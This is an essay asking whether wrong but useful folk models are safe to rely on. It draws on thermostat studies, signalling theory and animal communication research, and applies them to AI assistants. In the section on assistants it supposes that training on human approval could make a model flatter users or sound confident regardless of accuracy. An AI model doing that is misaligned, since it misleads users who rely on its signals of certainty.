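# Whether useful but mechanistically wrong folk models of AI systems are safe to rely on

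## What a folk model is and what it means to rely on one

A folk model is the everyday picture a person uses to predict how a system will behave, whether or not it matches how the system works. People form these models from experience and from talking with each other, and they have them for cars, ovens and now AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many users picture an assistant as something like a person, with beliefs, wants and a character. This picture is an inaccurate description of the software, but it often leads users to do the right thing. The question of whether such a model is safe to rely on predates AI and arises even with a household thermostat.

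The anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their homes and found two theories of what a thermostat does (*Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, 1986). In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it near the setting. In the valve theory, the dial controls how fast heat comes out, so turning it further produces heat faster. One informant, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared it to the gas pedal of a car.

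The valve theory is false for the typical home furnace. The furnace is either off or running at a single rate, so setting the dial to 85°F doesn't bring a cold room to 70°F any sooner than setting it to 70°F. Many people still believe the theory. Of the 12 people Kempton questioned most closely, two described the whole theory and at least three others described part of it. Kempton also cites a Welsh survey of 38 houses, in which 62% of residents expected a cold house to warm up faster with the thermostat turned all the way up. From small samples, Kempton roughly estimates that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the theory.

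In Kempton's judgement, the valve theory serves the people who hold it rather well. They turn the heat up in colder weather, which an ideal thermostat would make unnecessary, but in many real houses the outlying rooms do get cold when the weather does. When they come into a cold house, they turn the dial past the temperature they want. This can make sense too, because clothes, walls and furniture warm up more slowly than the air, and a person can still feel cold when the air has reached the right temperature. Most importantly, they expect a lower setting to burn less fuel, which gives them a reason to turn the thermostat down at night. They are right about the fuel, although the saving comes from a cooler house losing less heat through its shell and not from a valve.

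Some people with the better theory miss that last point. One informant's husband, reasoning from feedback, held that a lower setting overnight saved nothing because the furnace would have to reheat everything in the morning. The feedback theory does not imply this, but the husband had no theory of heat loss to go with it. The feedback theory also allows a person who still feels chilly to turn the dial up for a while, so Kempton's tally may make the valve theory look slightly better than it is. Still, Kempton thought that converting everyone to the feedback theory might waste more fuel than it saved if people also stopped turning the heat down at night.

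With a furnace, the valve theory mostly makes extra work for the people who hold it. They fiddle with the dial, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down. For a companion paper, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, Kempton monitored seven Michigan houses with instruments. One family moved the setting up and down all day, between 50°F and 86°F, and this worked. The next year a new head of household left the thermostat at one slightly higher setting, and the house used more energy, at least after a rough correction for the weather.

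### The same habits with a heat pump

A heat pump moves heat indoors from the outside air. *Data-Backed Backup Heat Behavior*, by Tudawe, King and colleagues, puts its efficiency at two to three times that of an electric resistance heater in the milder winter weather that makes up much of the heating season in northern Illinois. Many systems still include a resistance heater as backup, and the controls usually turn it on after a set time or at some temperature threshold. The Department of Energy's teaching notes, *Smart Thermostats and Dual Fuel Control* (2024), describe one such rule for heat pumps with gas backup, in which the backup has its own setpoint 3°F below the main one. Under that rule, someone who comes home to a room at 66°F and sets the thermostat to 75°F turns on the backup immediately, whereas at a setting of 68°F the heat pump would have run alone.

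The valve theory is in one respect more accurate for this machine than for the furnace, because a higher setting does bring heat faster. But the theory omits the fact that the extra heat costs more per unit.

The night setback has the same problem. With ordinary heating, according to the Department of Energy, turning the thermostat back by 7°F to 10°F for eight hours a day can save as much as 10% a year on heating and cooling. The department warns, however, that with a heat pump a winter setback can cancel the savings unless the thermostat is designed for heat pumps. Tudawe and colleagues metered 34 Illinois homes that had replaced gas furnaces with heat pumps. At one house, the residents let the temperature drop from about 74.5°F to 71°F overnight. Compared with a model of the same house without setbacks, the lower settings saved 605 kWh while they lasted, but reheating the house used an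 extra 952 kWh. The net increase was 347 kWh, or about $52, over the year. Under other assumptions about the house's heat load, the result ranged from a saving to a larger loss. Ramaraj and Winkler (2025), in *Minimizing Auxiliary Heat Use for Cold Climate Operation*, recorded a backup heater coming on after 6 a.m. to recover from a setback when it was above 40°F outdoors, although the settings should have kept the heater off above 35°F.

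The sums are small, and most of the Illinois homes used their backup heaters sparingly. But the habit that Kempton counted as the valve theory's chief benefit probably caused a loss at this one house, and a person who thinks of the dial as a valve has no way to see why. Both studies metered equipment rather than beliefs, so the link between the valve theory and a higher bill is an inference, though Tudawe and colleagues suggest that residents carry over what they know of gas furnaces. People may also adjust the dial more often with a heat pump. In *Energy and Comfort Evaluation of Air-source and Wall-embedded Heat Pumps*, Wu tested 32 people in a laboratory heated by a single-stage heat pump, and 19 of them turned the setting up although the machine had capacity to spare. Their main reasons were cold air movement and temperature swings.

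### Predicting a thing as one would predict a person

The valve theory is mechanistically wrong, meaning that it misdescribes the process that produces the behaviour, even where its predictions are correct. An anthropomorphic model is a folk model that predicts a system as one would predict a person. A model can have either property without the other. Bill's valve theory was wrong but involved no person, while the feedback theorists in Kempton's interviews, whose view was closer to the engineers', talked about the thermostat "feeling" too cold. Kempton interprets their model as a little person with a switch.

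In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) gave the person-like way of predicting its standard name, the intentional stance. He compares it with two others. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as when somebody reads off an alarm clock when it will ring without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Chess players predict a chess computer's moves this way. The stance also works on a thermostat, where Dennett calls it "a handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people who do not understand the engineering.

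Dennett would resist calling the intentional stance just a useful mistake when it works. According to *True Believers*, any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense, and although observers may choose whether to adopt the stance, its success or failure is an objective fact. Even if this is right, a person-like picture of a machine can still be mechanistically wrong, because that criticism concerns the underlying process, about which the stance assumes very little. Assuming so little lets people use the stance on systems they could never analyse, but it also means the stance doesn't help them tell when it will stop working. Dennett's example of this limit for the design stance is an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium, whose behaviour only physics will predict. Experiments are needed to find out how well attributed beliefs predict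 what a language model does.

People use more than beliefs and desires to predict each other. In *Do Apes Read Minds?*, Kristin Andrews (2012) argues that philosophers have given beliefs and desires far too much weight. People more often rely on someone's personality, mood, past behaviour or social role, and on what people normally do. A customer who asks a bank teller for $100 expects to get it because this has always worked before and handing out money is what tellers are for. People expect cash from a machine for the same reasons. An onlooker at a burning building expects a firefighter to attempt a rescue based only on the stereotype of firefighters. Knowing what somebody believes and wants may also be little help in predicting what they will do. Mary may turn up to a department meeting because of her tenure review, even though she believes Fred will be there and cannot stand him.

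If Andrews is right, a user can treat an assistant as a person without attributing any beliefs to it. The user might instead rely on a trait, expecting a courteous answer because the last fifty were courteous, or on a role, expecting caution about a legal question because that is how professionals talk. These predictions could be accurate where belief-based ones fail, or the reverse, depending largely on whether the assistant behaves like a consistent character.

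Andrews also points out that people predict each other poorly in unfamiliar situations. Few could say how a new colleague would react to a mugger, or how they would react themselves. According to simulation theory, one account of everyday prediction, people predict what someone will do by imagining that they have that person's beliefs and desires, then using their own reasoning to work out what to do. This is at least a suitable kind of method for predicting another human, but it may not be for software that works differently.

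An AI assistant begins as a large language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of instructions paired with good responses, and reward signals derived from people's preferences between answers. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, as Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, so the original model does not remain intact behind a removable filter. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. A sampling procedure picks each next token from the model's probabilities,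 and the company builds a product around the model with standing instructions, tools, safety filters and sometimes a store of saved information.

The chat window suggests a little person with a switch, although no step in this process requires one. Cheng and Murthy (2026) observe in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that chat products copy the turn-taking of messaging apps and add artificial "thinking" delays, and that Claude's interface showed the notice that the user is dealing with an AI in the smallest type on the screen. Someone who gives up the person-like picture may still hold an inaccurate one. The opposite view, that an assistant is "just autocomplete", is also a folk model, and Lin objects that it treats a true statement about the first stage of training as an account of everything the finished system can do.

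### Regret, and three tests of reliance

Judging whether reliance is safe takes some measure of what it costs. Regret is how much worse a person does by acting on the folk model than by acting on an accurate one. For a situation *s*, let V(accurate, *s*) be the value of the outcome a person can expect when acting on an accurate model, and V(folk, *s*) the value they can expect when acting on the folk model. Then:

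regret(*s*) = V(accurate, *s*) − V(folk, *s*)

The value can be money, comfort, health or anything else the person cares about. Regret is zero whenever the two models lead to the same action, even if the folk model is an absurd description.

In this comparison, an "accurate" model has to be accurate about everything that bears on the choice. The husband who saw no point in a night setback had the right theory of the switch, but he would have wasted more fuel than a valve theorist. The definition also leaves out the effort of learning the accurate model, which is often why people settle for a less accurate one. Kempton suspected that most householders would not bother to learn the additions that the feedback theory needs.

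Three tests use this measure:

- Average regret in familiar situations, meaning the situations in which the person formed the picture, each weighted by how often it comes up.
- Average regret after a distribution shift, that is, after a change to situations of another kind.
- Worst-case regret under adversarial pressure, where someone who wants the reliance to fail picks the situation. What counts is then the largest regret that this opponent can bring about, however rarely it would occur by chance.

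A folk model can have low average regret and still have high regret in the worst case. Suppose that relying on one costs its user nothing on 999 occasions out of 1,000 and $1,000 on the remaining one. Average regret is $1 per occasion, but an opponent who can produce the bad occasion at will can raise it to $1,000 every time.

The valve theory passes, or nearly passes, the test for familiar situations. People who hold it and have a furnace make extra trips to the dial and sometimes forget to turn it down, but otherwise they act much as an engineer would. The theory fails the test for a distribution shift when a heat pump with resistance backup is installed. The householder's beliefs and habits stay the same, but under the accurate model the dial should now be kept steady or changed gradually in small steps. The $52 at the Illinois house gives some idea of the scale. The thermostat example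 doesn't help us judge worst-case regret, because hardly anyone stands to gain from a householder's ideas about the dial.

### Errors about mechanism and errors about behaviour

An error about mechanism is a false belief about the process inside a system. An error about behaviour is a false prediction of what the system will do, including what it will cost. Only errors about behaviour cause harm directly, and a person can be badly wrong about a mechanism all their life without making an error about behaviour.

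Kempton's companion study contains an example. All the householders who gave clear answers thought, at least in part, that a house loses heat in proportion to the volume of air it heats. According to engineers, the heat is lost through the outer surface. The volume theory implies that closing off an interior room, one with no outside walls, saves fuel. That is false, but Kempton found no measurable consequence of the belief, because American houses seldom have large interior rooms. The rooms that people did shut all had outside walls, and shutting those does save heat.

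The engineering model also shows where this luck would run out. A householder might have to choose between closing an ordinary room with one outside wall and closing a slightly smaller addition with three. Someone who thinks in volumes would close the ordinary room because it is bigger, even though closing the addition would save more heat, and the choice would look to them like any other between a bigger room and a smaller one. An error about mechanism may do no harm for years, but it keeps a person from telling which new situation will be the harmful one.

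Experience does not always make up for it. At another of the Illinois homes, the heat pump broke down in October and the backup heater kept the house warm for nearly four weeks, using 2,362 kWh where the heat pump would have needed about 866. Someone who judges the heating by whether the room is warm would not notice the change. Tudawe and colleagues report that residents in such cases typically noticed nothing until a high bill arrived or the researchers told them.

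Memory in AI assistants is a similar case. A user who mentions an allergy and expects the assistant to take it into account ten minutes later, as a friend would, will usually be right. This is because the product feeds the earlier conversation back into the model with each new message, which has little to do with how a friend remembers. The model's weights do not change, as Lin explains, and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The allergy may therefore be lost in a very long conversation, or in a new one the next morning, unless the company has added a separate store and the allergy was saved there. A user who knows about the limit and the store would think to mention the allergy again, but one who pictures a friend's memory has no reason to expect a problem.

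## Signalling theory: how wrong readings can still guide good actions

Biologists, economists and philosophers use signalling theory to study how one party's behaviour comes to guide another's. The theory's simplest model shows how little two parties need to know about each other to cooperate.

### The Lewis signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis framed the signalling model in 1969. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) sets out its smallest version, with two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Imagine a lookout on a cliff and a boatman below. The fish are equally likely to be in the east bay or the west bay. The lookout can see which, and raises a red or blue flag. The boatman can see only the flag, and rows east or west. If he finds the fish, he and the lookout each gain 1. Otherwise, neither gains anything.

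Suppose the lookout always uses different flags for different bays, and the boatman always rows different ways for different flags. Each then has two possible policies, and the payoff to each player depends on how the policies combine:

| | Boatman rows east on red, west on blue | Boatman rows west on red, east on blue |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout raises red for east, blue for west | 1 | 0 |
| Lookout raises blue for east, red for west | 0 | 1 |

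Lewis called the two successful combinations signalling systems. Neither colour has a meaning of its own, so either system works. When the policies don't match, the flag still carries complete information about where the fish are, but the boatman rows to the wrong bay every time.

Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally and that each knows the other does. As *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains, Skyrms replaced this assumption with natural selection or simple learning. In one of Skyrms's learning models, the lookout has an urn for each bay, containing balls for the two flags, and the boatman has an urn for each flag, containing balls for the two directions. Each draws a ball from the relevant urn and acts on it. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind drawn to the same urn, which makes that choice more likely next time. Skyrms cites a proof that players who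 learn this way reach a signalling system with probability one.

Selection has much the same effect in a large population. If *p* is the share of players using some strategy, U(strategy) its average payoff and U the average payoff in the whole population, the share changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *p* × [U(strategy) − U]

Strategies that do better than average spread, and the two signalling systems are the only stable outcomes.

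Nothing in the urns represents the other player. The boatman could believe that the lookout is a ghost, or that red cloth attracts fish to the east bay, and he would still catch as many fish as someone who knew the truth, so his regret is zero.

The proof covers only the simplest game. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports experiments in which small groups of people quickly settled on what the signals meant when there were two equally likely states, but were less likely to do so when there were more states or when some states were more common than others.

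Skyrms also considers a game with three states but only two signals and two acts. Suppose the fish are sometimes in the shallows between the bays, and rowing east catches more of them than rowing west. The best system then uses one flag for both the east bay and the shallows. A boatman who thinks that red means "east bay" is wrong whenever the fish are in the shallows, but he catches no fewer fish as long as he can only row east or west. If he later gets a boat that can fish the shallows, he will need to know whether the fish are there or in the east bay, which the flags don't show and which his experience gave him no reason to ask.

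Research on animal minds has had the same difficulty telling theories apart when they predict the same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes an experiment in which low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a barrier hid from a dominant rival. Brian Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what others can see. Sceptics replied that a rule about where the rival's head and eyes were pointing would lead to the same choice. To separate the two explanations, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed testing chimpanzees in a situation they had not met before. They would first learn for themselves that goggles with one colour of frame block the view, and then see a rival wearing them. A rule about head direction would not help them work out whether the rival could see. Later experiments on this principle, with coloured boxes for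 chimpanzees and peepholes for ravens, gave positive results, although some sceptics still see other explanations.

### Signals, cues and manipulation

Unlike the flag in the Lewis game, much of what people and animals use to predict each other does not exist to be seen. *Signaling* (Smaldino, 2024) gives the standard definitions of signals and cues, from John Maynard Smith and David Harper. A signal is an act or structure that alters the behaviour of others, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. A cue is something others can use to guide their actions but that typically doesn't benefit its bearer, such as a limp that a wolf uses to choose which deer to chase. Smaldino adds that the definition of a signal could also cover learned and deliberate signals.

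*Redefining animal signaling* (Owren, Rendall and Ryan, 2010) illustrates the difference with a monkey whose infant has disappeared into a bush. The mother can find the infant by the shaking leaves or by its call. She learns the same thing from either, but only the call is a signal. If infants that shook the bush harder did better as a result, the shaking could evolve into a signal too.

Biologists have long disagreed about whether signals mainly inform receivers or manipulate them. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued for manipulation in 1978. Billings and Blumstein (2018), in *Communication*, take from them a definition in which the sender acts on the receiver's senses so that the receiver's behaviour changes to the sender's advantage. Dawkins and Krebs applied this view to a dog's bared teeth. An older theory held that slight lip movements before a bite became exaggerated because this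 made them more informative. Dawkins and Krebs thought that the slight movements had revealed that a bite was coming, and that once other animals were watching for them, exaggeration hid the dog's real state and made the display more effective.

Owren and colleagues go further and define signalling as influence, whether or not the receiver benefits. They object that biologists who speak of "encoded information" rarely say what it is, and that information in the strict mathematical sense is only a correlation between events. They point out that monkeys giving alarm calls show little intention to inform anyone, though their listeners often respond as if they had been told something.

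Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010), in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, reply that this leaves the receiver's behaviour unexplained. If a signal were useless to receivers on average, they would evolve to ignore it, and senders would no longer benefit from sending it. For example, if a deep croak makes rival frogs retreat, this response will last only if deep croaks tend to come from stronger frogs. Formal models largely support this argument. Noble, in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, found that signalling evolves only when it benefits both sender and receiver. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, found that the degree of common interest between sender and receiver strongly predicts how much information passes between them, although in rare cases much information passes with almost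 no common interest.

Owren and colleagues accept that receivers evolve resistance, but not that it always succeeds. Animals also use their ears and eyes for other things, such as finding food, so an animal may be unable to lose a weakness without losing something it needs. They think receivers are probably often at a slight disadvantage.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A signal can exist because it benefits the sender and still be worth heeding, which is roughly the position expressed in the title of Scarantino's *Animal communication as information-mediated influence*. But the argument from evolution guarantees receivers only an average benefit over the long run. It doesn't guarantee that they are protected on a particular occasion, or before they have had time to evolve or learn a response to a signal.

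### What keeps signals honest

The lookout has no reason to raise the wrong flag, because he would lose his share of the catch. Shared interests like these are the simplest source of honesty. Repeated dealings also encourage honesty, because a sender who will need to be believed later has a reason not to lie now.

Where interests conflict, biologists long looked to cost. Under Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, a peacock's tail is an honest sign of health because growing and carrying it is so wasteful that a sickly bird could not manage it. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest senders need not pay such a cost. Let *q* be a sender's true quality and *s* the quality it claims. Let H(*q*, *s*) be what it gains from receivers who believe the claim, and D(*q*, *s*) what the claim costs it. Honesty is stable if,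 for every false claim *s*,

H(*q*, *q*) − D(*q*, *q*) ≥ H(*q*, *s*) − D(*q*, *s*)

The cost of an honest claim, D(*q*, *q*), can be zero as long as false claims are costly enough. In the paper's toy example, a claim up to one's true quality costs nothing and anything above it is fatal, so every sender is honest at no cost. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general solution in which honest signals can even benefit the sender, without counting any response they get. For someone deciding whether to trust a signal, it is therefore more useful to ask what a false one would cost its sender than how costly the signal looks.

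Receivers can penalize false signals themselves if they can check them. A male sparrow's black bib indicates fighting ability and takes little to grow. Any rival can test this ability by starting a fight, and other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate it. A peahen has no comparable way to test a male's genes before she mates. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict signals that take little to produce where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and signals that take a lot to produce elsewhere. They put human language in the first group, with social punishment of liars helping to keep it honest.

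Checking a signal takes effort, though. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, note that a red deer stag must roar at full strength to learn how strongly a rival can roar, which may exhaust them both. Receivers therefore often rely on signs that take less effort to assess but are less reliable, and test them occasionally. Some cheating survives because receivers gain a lot from testing when cheats are common but little when they are rare.

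Animals can check less by remembering how an individual did before. Hens fight when they first meet and then keep to the resulting pecking order, which works because a hen's strength stays fairly constant. By contrast, a stag guarding his females may lose weight throughout the mating season, so last week's contest is a poor guide to today's. Animals can also judge by category, as a predator does when it tastes one yellow-and-black animal and then avoids them all. This spares the predator many unpleasant meals and protects harmless animals with the same colours.

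### How reliable a signal has to be

How reliable a signal must be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that fleeing costs an animal 1 unit and always saves it, while being caught costs 100. If *p* is the chance that a predator is there, staying put costs 100*p* on average. Fleeing is better when

100*p* > 1, or *p* > 1%

An alarm that is right only 2% of the time is therefore worth heeding. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this reasoning to explain why pain, vomiting and anxiety so often occur without real danger. A false alarm does little harm compared with a single failure to respond to a real threat.

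Now suppose the sign is a friendly one, such as a stranger's smile, and that trusting it gains 1 when it is right and loses 100 when it is wrong. If *r* is the chance that it is right, trusting pays when

*r* − 100(1 − *r*) > 0, or *r* > 100/101, which is about 99%

A sign that is right 90% of the time works very well as an alarm, because ignoring it leads to an average loss of 90 and heeding it to a loss of 1. The same accuracy is far too low for an invitation to trust, where acting on the sign loses 9.1 on average. Knowing that somebody's reading of another party is "90% accurate" is therefore little help in deciding whether to rely on it.

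Harmless scarlet kingsnakes have stripes like those of the venomous coral snake. Smaldino explains that this disguise keeps working as long as coral snakes are common enough. A predator that avoids all snakes with these stripes misreads every kingsnake, but each error means only a missed meal.

The 1% threshold comes from considering each decision on its own. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* begins with a model of this kind, then accounts for the energy an animal uses in fleeing. Where predators are common, an animal that fled from every faint sign would have no time to eat, so it has to tolerate more risk.

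The same arithmetic shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose a perfect check of the friendly sign reduces the payoff by *k*. If the sign is reliable enough to trust without checking, the check prevents an average loss of 100(1 − *r*), so it is worthwhile only when *k* is less than that. This limit is 0.5 for a sign that is right 99.5% of the time, and 0.01 for one that is right 99.99% of the time. People therefore have good reason to stop checking a sign that has almost never failed, which allows the occasional cheating that Dawkins and Guilford describe.

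### Evolutionary traps and sensory exploitation

A rule that has served an animal well can fail without any change in the animal. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this leads them to the water, but beside a lit road it can lead them inland. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which an animal keeps following a cue that used to lead to a good outcome but now leads to a bad one because the environment has changed. This is a failure under distribution shift, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

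Trusting people who smile can go from a gain to a loss even when smiles remain almost as reliable. Suppose trusting a trustworthy stranger gains 1 and trusting an untrustworthy one loses 100. In a town of 1,000 strangers, 950 are trustworthy and all of them smile, as do 5 of the 50 who are untrustworthy. A smile is right about 99.5% of the time, and trusting everyone who smiles brings a total gain of 950 − 500 = 450. In another town of 1,000, 200 are untrustworthy, and a tenth of them still smile. A smile is right nearly 98% of the time, but the same rule now loses 1,200, because 800 smiles are right and 20 are wrong. A visitor would see no difference in the smiles and would probably have to trust many people before meeting the first bad result.

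If all 50 untrustworthy strangers in the first town learn to smile, following the rule loses 4,050, although the town has no more dishonest people than before. This loss comes from adversarial pressure, and its size depends on how well the cheats know the rule.

Senders can also exploit a sensitivity that receivers already have. Male túngara frogs attract females with a whine and sometimes add one or more "chucks". Owren and colleagues report that the chuck makes the call much more attractive, even to females of related species whose males never produce it. One organ in the female's inner ear is most sensitive around the main pitch of the whine, and another around the main pitch of the chuck. Most likely, the sensitivity came first and the males' call evolved to fit it. Similarly, some fish have eyes that are good at spotting prey, which has favoured males with colours that those eyes see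 well.

This is called sensory exploitation, but it doesn't necessarily hurt the receiver. A call that suits the ear is easier to hear and locate, which can help the female as well as the male. But she can't rely on the call's appeal as evidence of his quality, because it would appeal just as much if it came from a poor mate.

### How far the comparison applies to assistants

Suppose an assistant writes "I'm not certain about this", and a user takes the words to express a feeling of doubt and looks the answer up. The user's theory may be mechanistically wrong, just as the boatman's belief in a ghost was, but checking answers that contain the phrase is still a good policy if they are wrong more often than answers without it. The policy's reliability depends on whether something maintains that correlation between the phrase and errors.

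Unlike many animals and their receivers, assistants and their users have not had many generations to adjust to each other. An assistant's apologies, courtesies and expressions of doubt come from human text and from post-training on people's preferences. Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, faced a related problem in applying the study of animal behaviour to robots. They decided against separating signals from cues, because designers create a robot's appearance and behaviour at about the same time and for the same purpose. They also describe people seeing meaning that no one intended, as when a robot moving to reset its navigation software looked confused or especially careful.

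The distinction still seems useful for assistants. A developer may choose the greeting deliberately, while the length of the answers is a side effect of training. But if people who compare answers happen to prefer longer ones, training will make answers longer for that reason, much as selection exaggerated the dog's lip movements. Length would then have become something like a signal, although nobody decided to make it one.

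The four sources of honesty apply to assistants to different degrees. The judgements below are inferences from what is known about training and from models developed for animals and people.

- **Shared interests hold in part.** A company that sells an assistant usually wants its answers to be right, and so does the user. But training on human approval rewards answers that people judge to be good, and the two come apart where people cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good.
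- **The cost of false claims is doubtful.** Confident wording takes a model no more effort when it is false. By the reasoning of Lachmann and colleagues this need not matter, provided that false claims bring a penalty. Training can supply one, but only for falsehoods that somebody or some automatic test detects.
- **Checking works for some claims.** A user can run a piece of code or open a cited page. It is much harder to check what an assistant says about its own reasons.
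- **Repeated dealings give weak protection.** A user who has been misled can stop trusting the assistant, but with the weights fixed, the pressure falls on the company, which may or may not correct the fault in a later version. Companies also replace the model behind a product, so a user's memory of good answers may be more like a stag's memory of an old contest than a hen's knowledge of her flock.

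Sensory exploitation is a more speculative comparison. Training on approval could strengthen flattery or a confident tone because people respond well to them, even if the answers don't improve. This could happen without anyone intending it, as it does in frogs, but developers can look for the problem and change the training.

Training on human text could make a model's expressions of doubt either reliable or unreliable. People tend to express doubt honestly, partly because they have reputations to protect. A model that copies their wording without having a reputation to protect might sound doubtful whether or not it is likely to be wrong, much as a harmless kingsnake has the stripes of a venomous snake. But people also express more doubt about difficult questions, and a model that predicts text well may learn that pattern along with the words. Signalling theory allows both outcomes, and a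 user who had seen the model answer only easy questions couldn't tell which had occurred.

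## Field and laboratory studies of animals and people misreading each other

In the signalling game, the boatman could hold a false theory of the lookout and still find the fish. Biologists and psychologists have studied real animals and people who act on each other's calls, postures and facial expressions. Some of their misreadings are harmless or even helpful, while others lead to a lost meal or an attack.

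### Honeyguides and honey hunters

In many parts of Africa, a wild bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests, which it is good at finding. It chatters to attract a person, then flies from tree to tree towards the nest. The people, who are good at subduing the bees with smoke and chopping the nest open, take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave.

Hunters also call to the birds, with sounds learned from their fathers or other elders. Yao hunters in northern Mozambique give a loud trill followed by a grunt, while Hadza hunters in northern Tanzania use a melodic whistle. Spottiswoode and Wood (2023), in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, tested whether the birds prefer the local sound. They simulated honey hunts in both places, making 77 trips of 15 minutes in Mozambique and 75 of 30 minutes in Tanzania, where they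 expected fewer birds. On each trip they played recordings of the Yao call, the Hadza whistle or a hunter calling his own name. The table gives the share of trips on which a honeyguide approached and offered to guide.

| | Hadza whistle | Yao trill and grunt | Hunter calling his name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania (Hadza area) | 81.5% | 24% | 26.1% |
| Mozambique (Yao area) | 25.9% | 73.1% | 50% |

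Spottiswoode and Wood conclude that honeyguides most likely learn the call of their local partners. Each sound faded with distance at about the same rate in both places, so the birds were not simply answering the call they could hear best. If they had an inborn liking for these calls, they would have answered both calls in both countries. Nobody has yet tested whether honeyguides learn the call from each other.

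The local call is worth a lot to a hunter. In an earlier study, Hadza hunters found 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide's help and 0.5 without it. Combining those rates with the response rates in Tanzania gives the number of nests a hunter there can expect to find per hour:

- whistling: 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 2.8
- trilling and grunting: 0.24 × 3.3 + 0.76 × 0.5 ≈ 1.2

A hunter who departs from the local convention does worse, as the lookout would in Lewis's game. As Wood says in the University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds*, birds and people both benefit from conforming, even if the sounds are arbitrary. The sounds may not be entirely arbitrary. Hadza hunters also stalk game, and some told the researchers that they whistle to sound like birds. The Yao call is recognisably human and might scare off elephants and buffalo, though the experiment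 did not test either idea.

The study also did not test what honeyguides and hunters believe about each other, so it is not evidence that either misunderstands the other. The playbacks support the idea that a learned convention and a shared gain can sustain cooperation between two species with very different minds. They also suggest where that cooperation would fail. A Hadza hunter who took his whistle to Mozambique would probably do no better than if he shouted his name, even though his whistle and his understanding of birds had not changed. And since a loudspeaker was enough to attract a guide, someone who did not intend to leave any wax could presumably attract one too, at least for a while. Honeyguides become more or less willing to guide depending on their experience with people.

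### The dog's guilty look

An owner comes home to find soil all over the floor and the dog crouching with its tail down and its eyes averted. Many owners take this "guilty look" to mean that the dog knows it did wrong. Hecht, Miklósi and Gácsi asked owners about it for *Behavioral assessment and owner perceptions of behaviors associated with guilt in dogs* (2012). According to Dog Law Reporter's detailed and critical account of the study, *Do Dogs Display Guilt after Eating Forbidden Hot Dogs?* (2012), 91.8% said that their dogs sometimes behaved guiltily and that this showed the dog knew it had done wrong.

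Surveys give different estimates of how common the belief is. In *Owners' Beliefs regarding the Emotional Capabilities of Their Dogs and Cats*, Pickersgill, Mills and Guo (2023) asked 438 owners which of 22 emotions their pets could express. Guilt came last, at 17%. The sample included cat owners, but too few to explain the whole gap between surveys. Owners may recognise a "guilty" posture more readily than they select guilt from a list of emotions.

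In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz of Barnard College tested whether dogs' guilty look comes from misbehaving or from being scolded. Owners told their dogs not to eat a treat and left the room. Either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter removed it, and the owner then returned and either scolded the dog or greeted it in a friendly way. Scolded dogs showed more of the guilty look whether or not they had eaten the treat. The look was most intense in dogs that were scolded without having eaten it, perhaps because they did not expect the scolding.

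Many owners object that their dog looks guilty before they have found the mess, when nobody has scolded it yet. Hecht and colleagues tested this claim with 64 dogs (Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* also describes the experiment). The owner put a plate of hot dog pieces on a low table, told the dog not to eat them and left the room for three minutes. When the owner returned, they could see the dog but not the plate, and had to judge from the dog's greeting whether it had eaten. The researchers could score 54 owners' judgments, and 40 were right.

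That is about 74%, well above chance, but the owners had more evidence than the greeting. Earlier in the session, they had watched what their dog did with the food while they were in the room. The researchers therefore looked separately at owners who had seen their dog obey the rule and so had no such reason to expect a theft. These owners did no better than chance. People who scored the videos without knowing which dogs had eaten also found no difference between the two groups.

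Dog Law Reporter objects that this selection leaves out many of the dogs, and a smaller sample does make a real but weak ability harder to detect. It also notes that dogs that ate the food looked guiltier afterwards than they had when first greeted, before any food appeared. The experiment also let the dogs decide whether to eat, so obedient and disobedient dogs may have differed in other ways.

Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced …?*, removed that difficulty by randomly assigning dogs to eat or not eat. They tested 96 dogs in Croatia, mostly at home or in other familiar places. After the owner had forbidden the food and left, the experimenter either let the dog eat it or took it away, then either put food back in the same spot or left the spot empty. This made four groups of 24. The owner returned, watched the dog for ten seconds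 without speaking to or touching it, and said whether it had eaten.

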